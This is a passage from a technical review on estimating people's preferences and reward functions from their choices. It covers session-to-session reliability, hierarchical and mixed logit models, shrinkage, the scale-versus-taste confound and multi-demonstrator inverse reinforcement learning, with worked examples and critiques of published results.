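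| A different mood each session | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Slow drift in values | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Keswani and colleagues' design provides close to 10,000 pairs of answers to the same question within a session, and Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment also repeated its comparisons within sessions. Neither paper separately reports how often answers changed within a session, so it is unknown how much of the inconsistency is noise.

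In the Swiss water survey, disagreement was 20% within a few minutes and 37% after six months. As a rough estimate, the difference of 0.17 corresponds to a typical change in choice probability of about 0.4, which is large. But the two figures cover different groups and cards, and people may have remembered their earlier answers after only a few minutes, which would lower the first figure and make the change look too large.

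Even a clear excess doesn't prove that values changed, because $p$ depends on consistency as well as on the reward. Fatigue pushes $p$ towards 0.5, so it can also raise disagreement between sessions. A researcher can check for fatigue by testing whether same-session disagreement is higher in later sessions.

Simplification is harder to rule out. People in Keswani and colleagues' stable group relied increasingly on their most important feature over the sessions. Someone who stops considering a patient's work hours will change some answers permanently, which looks the same as drift. Practice with the task could have a similar effect. For the unstable group, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and a measure of how far feature importance had shifted. That measure sums the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and it would also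 rise for someone whose estimates only fluctuate at random.

Separating noise from change is even harder with data from only one person. Five sessions give only 30 same-session pairs, so an estimated disagreement of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is nearly as large as the excess in the table. *Individual true and error model getting the most out of limited data* notes that experiments of this kind often need several sessions of an hour or more.

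### Rewards that vary over time

Drivers and animals rarely face exactly the same choice twice, so researchers who study their behaviour can instead build the change into the reward. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward of place $s$ at time $t$ as

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \epsilon_{k,t} \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

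Each $u_k$ is a fixed "goal map" that gives every place a reward, and the weights $\alpha$ set how much each map counts at a given moment. The weights follow a random walk, so each weight is its previous value plus a random step of typical size $\sigma$.

The model was applied to mice in a maze with 127 positions. For mice kept short of water, fitting it to 200 similar trips gave two reward maps, one centred on the water and the other on the exit to the home cage. Water had the higher reward for about the first six seconds of a trip, and home had the higher reward after that. The model predicted unseen trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward did. All the trips share one set of changing weights on the maps, so the result describes how rewards change during a typical trip, not how one mouse's values changed over the night.

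The choice of $\sigma$ helps determine how much change such a model reports. Take the driver whose comfort weight was 0.7 on Monday and 0.4 on Thursday, with a standard error of measurement of 0.07 in each session. Treat the interval between the two sessions as one step of the random walk. The best estimate of the change is then the observed change multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 2 \times 0.07^2}.$$

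The estimated fall in her weight is 0.003 with $\sigma$ at 0.01, 0.15 with $\sigma$ at 0.1, and almost the full 0.30 with $\sigma$ at 1. Ashwood and colleagues chose the value that best predicted unseen trips, which is sensible with 200 trips. Two sessions with one driver contain almost no information about $\sigma$, so the conclusion about whether she had changed would depend largely on the value the researcher assumed.

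The random walk also favours gradual change. If a mouse switches abruptly from seeking water to heading home, the inferred reward will change gradually when $\sigma$ is small. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead uses rewards that switch between discrete goals, and its results on animal data suggest that abrupt switches fit better than smooth change.

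Under any of these models, the reward may appear to change because the state omits something. A mouse that always prefers water when thirsty and home when not would make the same trips as a mouse whose reward changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) therefore lets behaviour depend on the animal's recent actions as well as its location. Similarly, the driver may always have wanted to be punctual and been running late only on Thursday.

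Ashwood and colleagues' model also has no separate scale parameter, so an animal that becomes tired and erratic would seem to want everything less.

### Which answer should count

When someone's moral views appear to change, a machine that is supposed to follow them could use the earlier answers, the later ones, some combination, or neither. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on why the answers changed.

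If a person's answers differ between sessions only because of noise, the researcher should pool all the sessions, since using only the last of five would discard 80% of the evidence. If her values drifted, pooling gives roughly the values she held halfway through, so the researcher should give recent answers more weight. A change with an obvious cause, such as the Belgian lockdown in the vaccination survey, is easier to accept as real.

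It is hard to tell which answers to trust from people who came to rely on fewer features. They may have grown tired, in which case their earlier answers reflect more careful thought, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices, which would make their later answers better. Where preferences haven't yet formed, Keswani and colleagues suggest that the researcher count neither set of answers and keep asking.

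Choices alone can't distinguish these cases, so they recommend asking people for their reasons. Explanations have problems of their own. Among those who finished all five sessions, people with consistent answers tended to have the largest gap between the importance they said each feature had and its importance in the fitted model. They used few features but named many. (This difference was only borderline significant, and two other measures of the gap showed none.)

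Predictive accuracy isn't enough to tell a changed preference from a noisy answer either. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted kidney decisions better than a model built on stable preferences, but it still recommended that automated decisions take stable preferences into account. A model can accurately predict the answers someone gives when she is tired, even if she wouldn't want a hospital to use them.

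Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person may also be indifferent between two patients and pick either one. Her values are then stable even if her answers change, and more sessions won't reveal a preference because she has none. The choice still matters to the patients, so a system that learns from her answers needs to recognise the tie instead of treating her last pick as a preference.

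## Separating differences between people from estimation noise

The noise that makes one person contradict herself also makes people with the same values look different. Suppose a researcher fits a comfort weight separately to each of 40 drivers. The weights average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each has a standard error of 0.4 because nobody supplied many trips. Taken at face value, this spread means that about six of the 40 have a negative weight and dislike gentle driving. But 40 drivers with identical values would also produce different weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. (Assume for now that all the drivers choose equally consistently, so their weights are on the same scale.)

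### Subtracting the noise

If the errors are independent of the true weights, the variances add up:

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}.$$

The observed variance is 0.5², or 0.25, and the sampling variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the true weights, so their standard deviation is 0.3 and about two drivers dislike gentle driving, not six. The reliability is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

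The researcher has to average the squared standard errors, not the standard errors themselves. If half the drivers had a standard error of 0.2 and half had 0.6, the average standard error would still be 0.4, but the average sampling variance would be 0.20 and the true standard deviation only 0.22.

The result is also uncertain because there are only 40 drivers. Even if the standard errors are exactly right, the 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.50 for the true standard deviation and 0.05 to 0.61 for the reliability. The drivers could be nearly identical or differ as much as their raw weights do.

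### Shrinkage

The same figures improve the estimate for a single driver. Suppose her fitted weight is 1.0. Drivers with unusually high estimates tend to be those whose errors happened to be positive, so her true weight is probably lower. Shrinkage moves her estimate towards the group mean in proportion to its noise:

$$0.5 + 0.36 \times (1.0 - 0.5) = 0.68.$$

Across the group, this reduces the typical error from 0.4 to 0.24, but it makes the estimate worse for a driver whose true weight is 1.0.

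The more data a driver supplies, the less her estimate moves. With four times as many trips, her standard error would be 0.2 and her estimate would fall only to 0.85. With a ninth as many, the standard error would be 1.2 and the estimate would fall to 0.53. Drivers with few trips therefore all look typical, and a researcher who compares occasional drivers with frequent ones could mistake this effect of sample size for a difference in character.

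### Estimating everyone together

Fitting each driver separately and shrinking the estimates afterwards fails when a driver has made only a few choices. If a driver took the gentler option all five times she had one, the weight that best fits her choices is infinite. A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the individual weights and the group distribution at the same time.

It starts with the likelihood for each person. Given a weight $w$, the softmax rule gives the probability of everything driver $i$ did:

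$$L_i(w) = \prod_t P(a_{it}\,|\,s_{it}, w).$$

The second part is a population distribution, which describes how weights vary between drivers. A common choice is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then averages each driver's likelihood over all the weights she might have, and multiplies the results across drivers:

$$\prod_i \int L_i(w)\, N(w;\mu,\sigma^2)\, dw.$$

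The researcher finds the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that maximize this product, or gives them a prior and works out which values are plausible. If $\sigma$ is too small, the model can't explain drivers who keep choosing differently from the rest. If it is too large, the average includes many weights that predict everyone's choices badly. To estimate one driver's weight, the researcher weighs each possible $w$ by both her likelihood and the population distribution, which gives the driver with five gentle choices a high but finite weight.

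When the individual model is a logit, economists call this a mixed logit. Brouwer and colleagues fitted one to the Swiss water survey. The integral usually has no exact solution, so the software draws many weights from the population distribution and averages the likelihood over them.

A latent class model replaces the normal distribution with a few types of people. If type $c$ has weight $w_c$ and makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the population, the product becomes

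$$\prod_i \sum_c \pi_c\, L_i(w_c),$$

and the probability that driver $i$ belongs to type $c$ is proportional to $\pi_c L_i(w_c)$. This suits a population with distinct camps, but the model treats everyone in a camp as having exactly the same reward.

### Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the hierarchical model to behaviour over many steps. Each demonstrator has her own reward and scale parameter, both drawn from population distributions that the model also learns. Their simplest algorithm draws candidate population distributions, draws a reward and a scale parameter from them for every demonstrator, and weights the whole draw by how well it predicts all the demonstrations.

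In a test of a version of the hierarchical model, simulated demonstrators each gave one 50-step demonstration in random environments. As demonstrators were added, policies based on the model's inferred rewards improved, while policies from a model that assumed one shared reward slowly got worse. The simulated rewards came from the kind of population the hierarchical model assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

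The counterpart of latent classes came a year later in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012), which groups trajectories by the reward that best explains them, without fixing the number of groups in advance. The algorithm proposes a group for each trajectory in turn. It proposes larger groups more often, and a constant $\alpha$ sets the chance of proposing a new group with its own reward. The trajectory is likely to move if the proposed group's reward explains it better than its current group's. After each pass through the trajectories, the algorithm adjusts the groups' rewards.

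One test used three simulated drivers with different rewards on a three-lane highway. The table shows the average regret under each driver's true reward. The older clustering method needs a maximum number of groups.

| Method | Regret | Regret on a new trip | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each trajectory | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
| Older clustering, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
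| Older clustering, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |

Good grouping reduced regret by about a third compared with separate fits, but bad grouping made it almost nine times as high. With a maximum of three groups, the older method often merged drivers who wanted different things. In a simpler grid environment, neither clustering method did much better than separate fits when each agent supplied only a few trajectories.

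Both methods group trajectories rather than people, so one driver's Monday and Thursday trips can end up in different groups. A researcher who knows who was driving could check how often this happens as a crude measure of test-retest reliability.

Demonstrators with different rewards will look like one type if their surroundings lead them to behave the same way. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built on Choi and Kim's method and tested their version on a grid of coloured objects. They simulated ten trajectories from an agent that liked red and disliked blue, and ten from an agent with the opposite tastes. The program sorted all 20 correctly. When they added a third type, which liked black, the program's agreement with the true grouping was 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another, where 0 is chance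 and 1 is perfect. The first grid contained no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only show that it avoided red. On the second, the program repeatedly merged the blue and black types because their routes overlapped.

Even the perfect sorting didn't produce weights close to the true ones. After scaling both sets of weights to length 1, Katupilla and Lakshminath found an average distance of 1.355 between them. Two unrelated sets would typically be about 1.41 apart. A single reward fitted to all 20 trajectories came closer, at 1.194. Some of this distance may be harmless, since adding the same amount to the weights of all eight colours changes no behaviour. Still, a distance this large is hard to reconcile with their statement that the method recovered the relevant weights accurately.

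### Two sessions in one model

A hierarchical model fitted to a single session separates differences between drivers from the noise in their choices, but it does not separate lasting differences from the effects of that day. Of the true variance of 0.09 in the comfort weights, perhaps 0.06 reflects lasting differences and 0.03 reflects who was tired or late on Monday. The commentary *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* makes a similar objection to relying on hierarchical models alone, because it is hard to find what correlates with an effect that the same person shows on some occasions and not on others.

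With two sessions, the model can draw each driver's pair of weights, $w_{i1}$ and $w_{i2}$, from a joint normal distribution. Its means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, its standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the two weights are linked by

$$\text{Cov}(w_{i1}, w_{i2}) = \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the reliability after removing estimation noise. For the 40 drivers it is 0.06/0.09, or 0.67, whereas the separately fitted weights from the two sessions would correlate at 0.06/0.25, or 0.24. More trips per driver would raise the correlation between the fitted weights but not $\rho$, so $\rho$ is easier to compare between studies of different lengths. Because each session has its own mean, $\rho$, like a consistency ICC, does not reflect any shift that all the drivers share.

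Pike and colleagues also estimated reliability this way and credit the method to Haines and colleagues. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) used it in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* with 50 people who did two tasks twice, two weeks apart. In the bandit task, participants chose 200 times between four options whose chances of winning and losing kept changing. In the gambling task, they chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, with amounts tailored to each person's earlier choices. The table compares the correlation between sessions when each is fitted separately with the correlation estimated inside the joint model.

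| Parameter | Separate fits | Joint model | 95% interval, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, learning rate for rewards | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Bandit, learning rate for punishments | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Bandit, sensitivity to rewards | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Bandit, sensitivity to punishments | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.85 |
| Bandit, lapses (random answers) | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.65 to 0.68 |
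| Gambling, loss aversion | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Gambling, risk aversion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Gambling, scale | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.96 |

Loss and risk aversion are the closest of these to reward weights, and they were very stable. Tailoring the gambles may have helped, because choices near a person's point of indifference reveal the most about their preferences.

The lapse parameter shows why the interval matters. The separate fits give its correlation an interval from −0.24 to 0.33, which seems to rule out a stable trait, but the joint model's interval is so wide that the data are compatible with almost any correlation. Mkrtchian and colleagues also found this parameter hard to recover from simulated data and advise against drawing conclusions from it.

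A high corrected reliability doesn't mean that the estimate for any one person is good. Mkrtchian and colleagues used the parameters from each person's first session to predict that person's choices in the second. In the gambling task, people's own parameters predicted their choices better than the group's average did. In the bandit task they did not, even though four of the five parameters had corrected reliabilities from 0.64 to 0.85. People's own parameters still beat the average prediction from other people's parameters, but that is an easier test because other people's estimates contain their own peculiarities and errors.

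### One parameter near zero

Brands, Knauth and colleagues (2026), in *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, applied a joint model to 63 people who did a learning task twice, once after a placebo and once after tyrosine, which the body uses to make dopamine. The correlation between sessions was 0.59 for the tendency to explore uncertain options, 0.65 for the tendency to repeat the previous choice, and −0.02 for the scale parameter.

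Brands and colleagues attribute the last correlation to the tyrosine supplement, which made choices follow expected payoffs more closely. But the correlation would not have changed if tyrosine had raised everyone's scale parameter by the same amount. People may have responded to it very differently, or the parameter may be unstable even without it. Practice could also have lowered the correlation. Some people took tyrosine in their first session and others in their second, so any gain in consistency from practice would have raised the tyrosine value for some and the placebo value for others. Brands and colleagues caution that the three correlations aren't pure measures of retest reliability.

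### How wide the corrected intervals are

Correcting a correlation for noise doesn't add any information about the people, so the corrected value can be very uncertain. With 40 drivers, the raw correlation of 0.24 has a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.51. Dividing by the reliability of 0.36 gives a corrected correlation of 0.67, with an interval from −0.21 to 1.43. A Bayesian model would keep the result below 1, but it could still be anything from no stability to perfect stability. With 400 drivers, the interval would be 0.40 to 0.92, still assuming that the reliability of 0.36 is known.

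In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) analysed 24 tasks that measure how well people suppress a distracting response. They found that trial noise was about eight times as large as the differences between people. If both are standard deviations, the difference between two conditions with 100 trials each has a reliability of only 0.44. They also found that Spearman's correction was unstable at this level of noise.

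The prior matters more when the data are weak. Yang and Rouder (2026), in *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, give an example in which a true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.41 in the raw scores, and a hierarchical model brings the estimate back to about 0.7. They then used simulations to compare three common priors for the variances and correlations. With the inverse Wishart prior, the fastest to compute, the estimated correlations were too high when the prior assumed too little variation between people and too low when it assumed too much. The LKJ prior, which treats correlations separately from variances, hardly had this problem but could take orders of magnitude longer to compute. Researchers who report a corrected reliability should therefore say which prior they used and whether another gives a similar result.

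Joint estimation doesn't raise every correlation. The correlations for three of Pike and colleagues' parameters stayed at zero. In *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, a hierarchical reanalysis raised retest reliability from moderate at best to good or excellent for most measures, but correlations between different tasks remained poor. If the method raised correlations regardless of the data, it should have raised those between tasks too.

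### Correlating estimates that the model has already combined

A joint model exaggerates agreement between sessions when researchers correlate its estimates for each session. The model uses Thursday's trips to improve each driver's Monday estimate and Monday's trips to improve the Thursday estimate, so the two estimates share data. For the 40 drivers, they would correlate at about 0.88, although the true weights correlate at 0.67. Mkrtchian and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the model's correlation parameter instead.

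Estimates from two separate hierarchical models have a correlation that is too low instead. If every driver's weight is equally noisy, shrinkage moves all the estimates by the same proportion, and their correlation stays at 0.24. *Replicate Me if You Can*, a study of reading, measures reliability as the correlation between individual estimates from two sessions. Such a correlation can be too high or too low, depending on whether the model links the sessions.

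### A population with the wrong shape

Suppose the 40 drivers are of two types, half with a comfort weight of 0.2 and half with 0.8. The mean is still 0.5 and the standard deviation is still 0.3. A normal population model would fit both numbers correctly but be wrong about individuals. It would leave a driver's raw estimate of 0.5 unchanged, even though no driver has a true weight of 0.5 and she is equally likely to be either type.

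Plotting the raw weights wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two types are only 0.6 apart. With a standard error of 0.4, they blur into a single hump unless the gap is more than 0.8. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, since a latent class model will divide drivers into a few types even if they vary smoothly. Comparing how well the two models predict held-out trips is a better guide than the population distribution either model estimates, although with noisy data the two may predict equally well.

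### Consensus produced by the prior

Shrinkage corrects each driver's estimate but makes the drivers as a group look too similar. The raw weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true weights 0.3, and the shrunken weights only 0.18. Two drivers with raw weights of 0 and 1 have shrunken weights of 0.32 and 0.68. Someone who plotted the shrunken weights, or measured the distances between the shrunken rewards, would overestimate how much the drivers agree.

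The spread of the estimates is too small because it leaves out the uncertainty about each driver. One driver's estimate of 0.68, for example, still has a standard deviation of 0.24. Adding the variance of the estimates, 0.18², to the variance from this uncertainty, 0.24², gives the true variance of 0.09. So the researcher should report $\sigma$ with its interval, or draw one plausible weight for each driver and look at the spread of the draws.

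Retests have the same problem. If Monday's and Thursday's estimates both shrink by a factor of 0.36, so do the changes between them. The ICC stays the same, but the standard error of measurement falls from 0.44 to 0.16, which makes each driver seem almost three times as consistent.

The illusion is strongest for a weight that the data barely constrain. Suppose the reward also includes a weight for overtaking, and almost nobody had a chance to overtake. All 40 estimates will then lie close to the group mean, which itself depends mostly on the researcher's prior. The drivers will seem to agree about overtaking, even though their trips provide almost no evidence of their preferences. A warning sign is that each driver's uncertainty about the weight is nearly as wide as the population distribution, which means her own trips added almost no information.

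In small groups, the estimate of $\sigma$ can also be zero by chance. With ten drivers whose true weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, the observed variance would be smaller than the sampling variance nearly a quarter of the time. The estimate of $\sigma$ would then be zero, and shrinkage would give all ten drivers the same weight. A prior that rules out zero prevents this, but the estimated disagreement would then depend partly on that prior. The researcher can find out how much by simulating ten drivers who agree and ten who don't, and checking whether the model can tell the two groups apart.

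## Differences in taste and differences in consistency

The calculations for the 40 drivers assumed that everyone chooses equally consistently. Real drivers differ in consistency, and their choices identify only the product of the scale parameter and the weights.

Suppose one driver has weights of 2 for comfort and 1 for speed, and a scale parameter of 0.5. Another has weights of 1 and 0.5, and a scale parameter of 1. Multiplying the weights by the scale parameter gives 1 for comfort and 0.5 for speed for both drivers. If one route is better by a unit of comfort and otherwise the same, both drivers take it 73% of the time. A careless driver with strong preferences therefore looks the same as a careful driver with weak ones, however many trips the researcher records. Repeating the same choice doesn't help, because the chance that a driver gives the same answer twice depends on the same 73%.

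### Effects on comparisons between people

The table shows the weights a researcher would get for four drivers with the scale fixed at 1, ignoring estimation noise.

| Driver | True weights (comfort, speed) | Scale | Fitted weights | Comfort divided by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 1, 0.5 | 3 | 3, 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 0.5 |

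The raw fitted weights are misleading here. B and C have the same true weights, but the Euclidean distance between their fitted weights is 2.24, compared with only 1.5 for B and D, whose priorities are opposite.

Comparing ratios correctly groups A, B and C together and leaves D on her own. It can't show that A cares twice as much as B, which would matter to someone deciding whose comfort to sacrifice. Willingness to pay has the same limit, because it measures how many francs each person would give up, and treating this as strength of feeling assumes that a franc matters equally to everyone.

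Correlation-based distances such as EPIC would also be 0 between A, B and C if their rewards were known exactly. But careless people's rewards are harder to estimate, because halving the scale halves the fitted weights while their estimation error stays about the same (as long as choices are far from certain). If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in a careful driver's inferred reward, it makes up about half for a driver with half her scale. Two careful drivers with identical tastes would then be 0.32 apart, and two careless ones 0.50 apart. A careless group can therefore seem to have more varied tastes than a careful one, even when everyone in it wants the same thing.

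### The generalised multinomial logit

Economists have argued about this confound because it affects how they interpret the mixed logit, which usually assumes that people's weights are normally distributed. Louviere and Eagle (2006), in *Confound it! That pesky little scale constant messes up our convenient assumptions*, were among those who objected that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale.

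Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, responded with a model that includes both. It writes the fitted weights of person $n$ as

$$\theta_n = \beta_n\mu + \left[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\beta_n\right]\eta_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of average weights, $\beta_n$ is the person's scale, and $\eta_n$ is her departure from the average weights. The scale has a lognormal distribution, which keeps it positive, and $\eta_n$ has a normal distribution. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the scale also multiplies $\eta_n$. Without $\eta_n$, people have the same tastes and differ only in consistency. If $\beta_n$ is 1 for everyone, the model is an ordinary mixed logit.

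Fiebig and colleagues compared the models on ten sets of survey choices, about subjects from medical procedures to pizza delivery. A model with varying scale did best in all ten on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The generalised model did best in seven and the scale-only model in three. The generalised model better described people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people who choose almost at random. Scale alone accounted for far more of the improvement in fit for medical decisions and mobile phones than for simpler purchases. Fiebig and colleagues suggest that complex options make differences in consistency more important.

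Their paper also concedes the central difficulty, that choices alone cannot distinguish variation in scale from proportional variation in all of a person's weights.

### The reply from Hess and Rose

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that the new model doesn't separate scale from taste, because choices identify only the distribution of their products $\theta_n$. A mixed logit that lets the weights correlate already allows for differences in scale, which make all of a person's weights large or small together. Adding a separate scale may improve the fit only because a lognormal variable times a normal one has a more flexible distribution than a normal one alone. They object in particular to *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (Greene and Hensher, 2010), which interprets such estimates as separate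 measures of scale and taste.

The 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes differing in time and cost illustrate this. The table gives the log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Distribution of tastes | Can tastes correlate? | No separate scale | Separate scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | −9663.57 | −9367.48 |
| Normal | Yes | −9653.97 | −9347.30 |
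| Lognormal | No | −9462.84 | −9326.45 |
| Lognormal | Yes | −9326.70 | −9323.86 |

With normal tastes, adding a separate scale improves the log-likelihood by about 300, but this may reflect a more flexible distribution rather than differences in how consistent people are. With lognormal tastes, a lognormal scale adds no flexibility, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. The improvement is then under 3, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error.

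Two of the lognormal models fit almost equally well, at −9326.45 and −9326.70. They imply nearly the same distribution of fitted weights, with a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of the time and cost weights. In one model, all of that correlation comes from variation in scale, and the estimate of how much scale varies is 18 standard errors from zero. The other model has no separate scale, and the correlation comes from tastes. Since both models fit the data about equally well, a highly significant scale estimate is not evidence that scale varies.

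Assuming that people share the same tastes and differ only in consistency can also distort the estimates of those tastes. In the Danish data, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was about 38 kroner in a model with one fixed set of weights. Letting only the scale vary improved the log-likelihood by 1,121 but lowered the estimate to under 9 kroner.

Hess and Train (2017) extend the criticism in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. With eight attributes, a full mixed logit has 28 correlations between weights, while the usual form of the generalised model has a single parameter for all of them. This parameter absorbs every source of correlation. For example, people who respond to rebates on efficient appliances may also respond to cheap loans, while people who hate borrowing may want rebates instead. If the weights on rebates and loans correlate at 0.3, nobody can tell how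 much of that comes from each of these tendencies and how much from scale.

Hess and Rose's argument about what choices can identify applies to any dataset. The generalised model can still be useful, because its more flexible distribution may predict choices better.

### Information that could separate scale from taste

To separate differences in taste from differences in consistency, a researcher needs data besides the choices, or a further assumption. Hess and Rose suggest explaining scale by something measurable, such as the complexity of the choice task. This works only if complexity affects how consistently people choose and not what they want. They also suggest a joint model in which the scale has to explain a separate measurement as well, such as how engaged people were with the survey. A reward that isn't a simple weighted sum can also separate the two, but researchers rarely use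 one.

A researcher could measure each person's consistency in a calibration task with known payoffs, such as choices between sums of money, and use it to rescale that person's driving weights. This method assumes that everyone wants the money equally and that consistency carries over between tasks. Pike and colleagues found weak correlations between tasks, which makes the second assumption doubtful.

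### One reward and unequal skill

The same confound arises in inverse reinforcement learning when demonstrators differ in skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that there is one true reward and that each demonstrator departs from it in two ways. She may misjudge the reward, and she may act inconsistently. With features $\phi$ and shared weights $w$, demonstrator $i$ follows a softmax policy with scale $\beta_i$ for the reward

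$$R_i(s,a) = (w + \delta_i)\cdot\phi(s,a),$$

where $\delta_i$ is her personal bias.

The method, called IRLEED, starts from initial estimates and repeats two steps. It computes the policy each demonstrator would follow under the current estimates, then compares the features that policy produces with those in the demonstrator's recordings. If a demonstrator drove more gently than predicted, the method raises both her own weight on gentle driving and the shared one. Demonstrators with a higher $\beta_i$ have more influence on the shared weights. A demonstrator's $\beta_i$ rises if her recorded behaviour scores higher than the predicted policy under her estimated reward, and falls if it scores lower.

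Her behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i(w+\delta_i)$. With five demonstrators and two features, the model has 17 unknowns (two shared weights, ten biases and five scales), but the behaviour can determine only ten numbers. Suppose one driver's fitted weights for comfort and speed are 2 and 1, and another's are 1 and 2. With both scales at 1, the following explanations fit equally well:

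| Shared weights | First driver's bias | Second driver's bias | Sum of squared biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 10 |

In the first row both drivers are slightly wrong about a common goal, in the second only one of them is, and in the third they share nothing. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward isn't the only solution and that nothing in the basic fit rules out a shared reward of zero. Their practical version therefore penalises large biases. In this example a penalty on squared biases selects the first row, so the method would report a common reward halfway between the two drivers even if each wanted exactly what she pursued. (The units need fixing too. Dividing every weight and bias by ten and multiplying every scale by ten would cut this penalty a hundredfold without changing any prediction.)

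IRLEED did well in tests where its main assumption was true. In a simulated grid world, five demonstrators had random biases around a single true reward. Across 121 combinations of bias and inconsistency, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from standard IRL, which treats all the recordings as coming from one expert.

Another test combined a simulated expert's play with recordings of skilled human players. IRLEED scored 910 in the video game Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, while the algorithm it builds on scored 755 and 8,182. The human recordings had different colours and timing from the simulated ones, so the gain may reflect better handling of mismatched data and isn't evidence that the players valued the same things. Outside the grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani didn't check whether the inferred rewards were right, and they offer no guarantee that the method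 recovers a better reward than standard IRL.

### Rewards compatible with every demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without the softmax rule. They ask the researcher to declare a bound $b_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return. A reward $R$ is compatible with her if

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_k) \le b_k,$$

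where $\pi_k$ is her policy and $J_R$ is the return under $R$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method finds the compatible rewards for each demonstrator and keeps those compatible with all of them. To fix the scale, rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions.

The main assumption is that the declared bounds are loose enough not to exclude the true reward. Adding a demonstrator can then only shrink the set of remaining rewards or leave it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations that nobody else visited and her bound is tight enough. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are close to correct if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small enough bound. They prove the same when all the demonstrators perform poorly, provided that every seriously wrong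 reward violates at least one demonstrator's constraint.

Many rewards usually remain, so the method picks the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a deliberately bad policy. In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each knew about a different portal. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a similar language-model experiment, each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. In both experiments, all the demonstrators had the same goal by design.

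When demonstrators may have different goals, the declared bounds can decide the result. Suppose one driver always takes the fast lane and another always takes the slow lane, in a single choice between the two:

| Bound for the fast driver | Bound for the slow driver | Rewards compatible with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 for each lane |
| 0 | 1 | Any with at least 0.5 for the fast lane |
| 1 | 0 | Any with at least 0.5 for the slow lane |

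Every row uses the same recordings, but the shared reward reflects the taste of whichever demonstrator the researcher declares skilled. Finding a compatible reward doesn't show that the demonstrators agree either, because a constant reward is compatible with everyone. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues recognise that the true bounds may be unknown and suggest starting with loose bounds, then tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That performance depends on whose behaviour or goals the validation data represent.

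### When skill and taste explain the same behaviour

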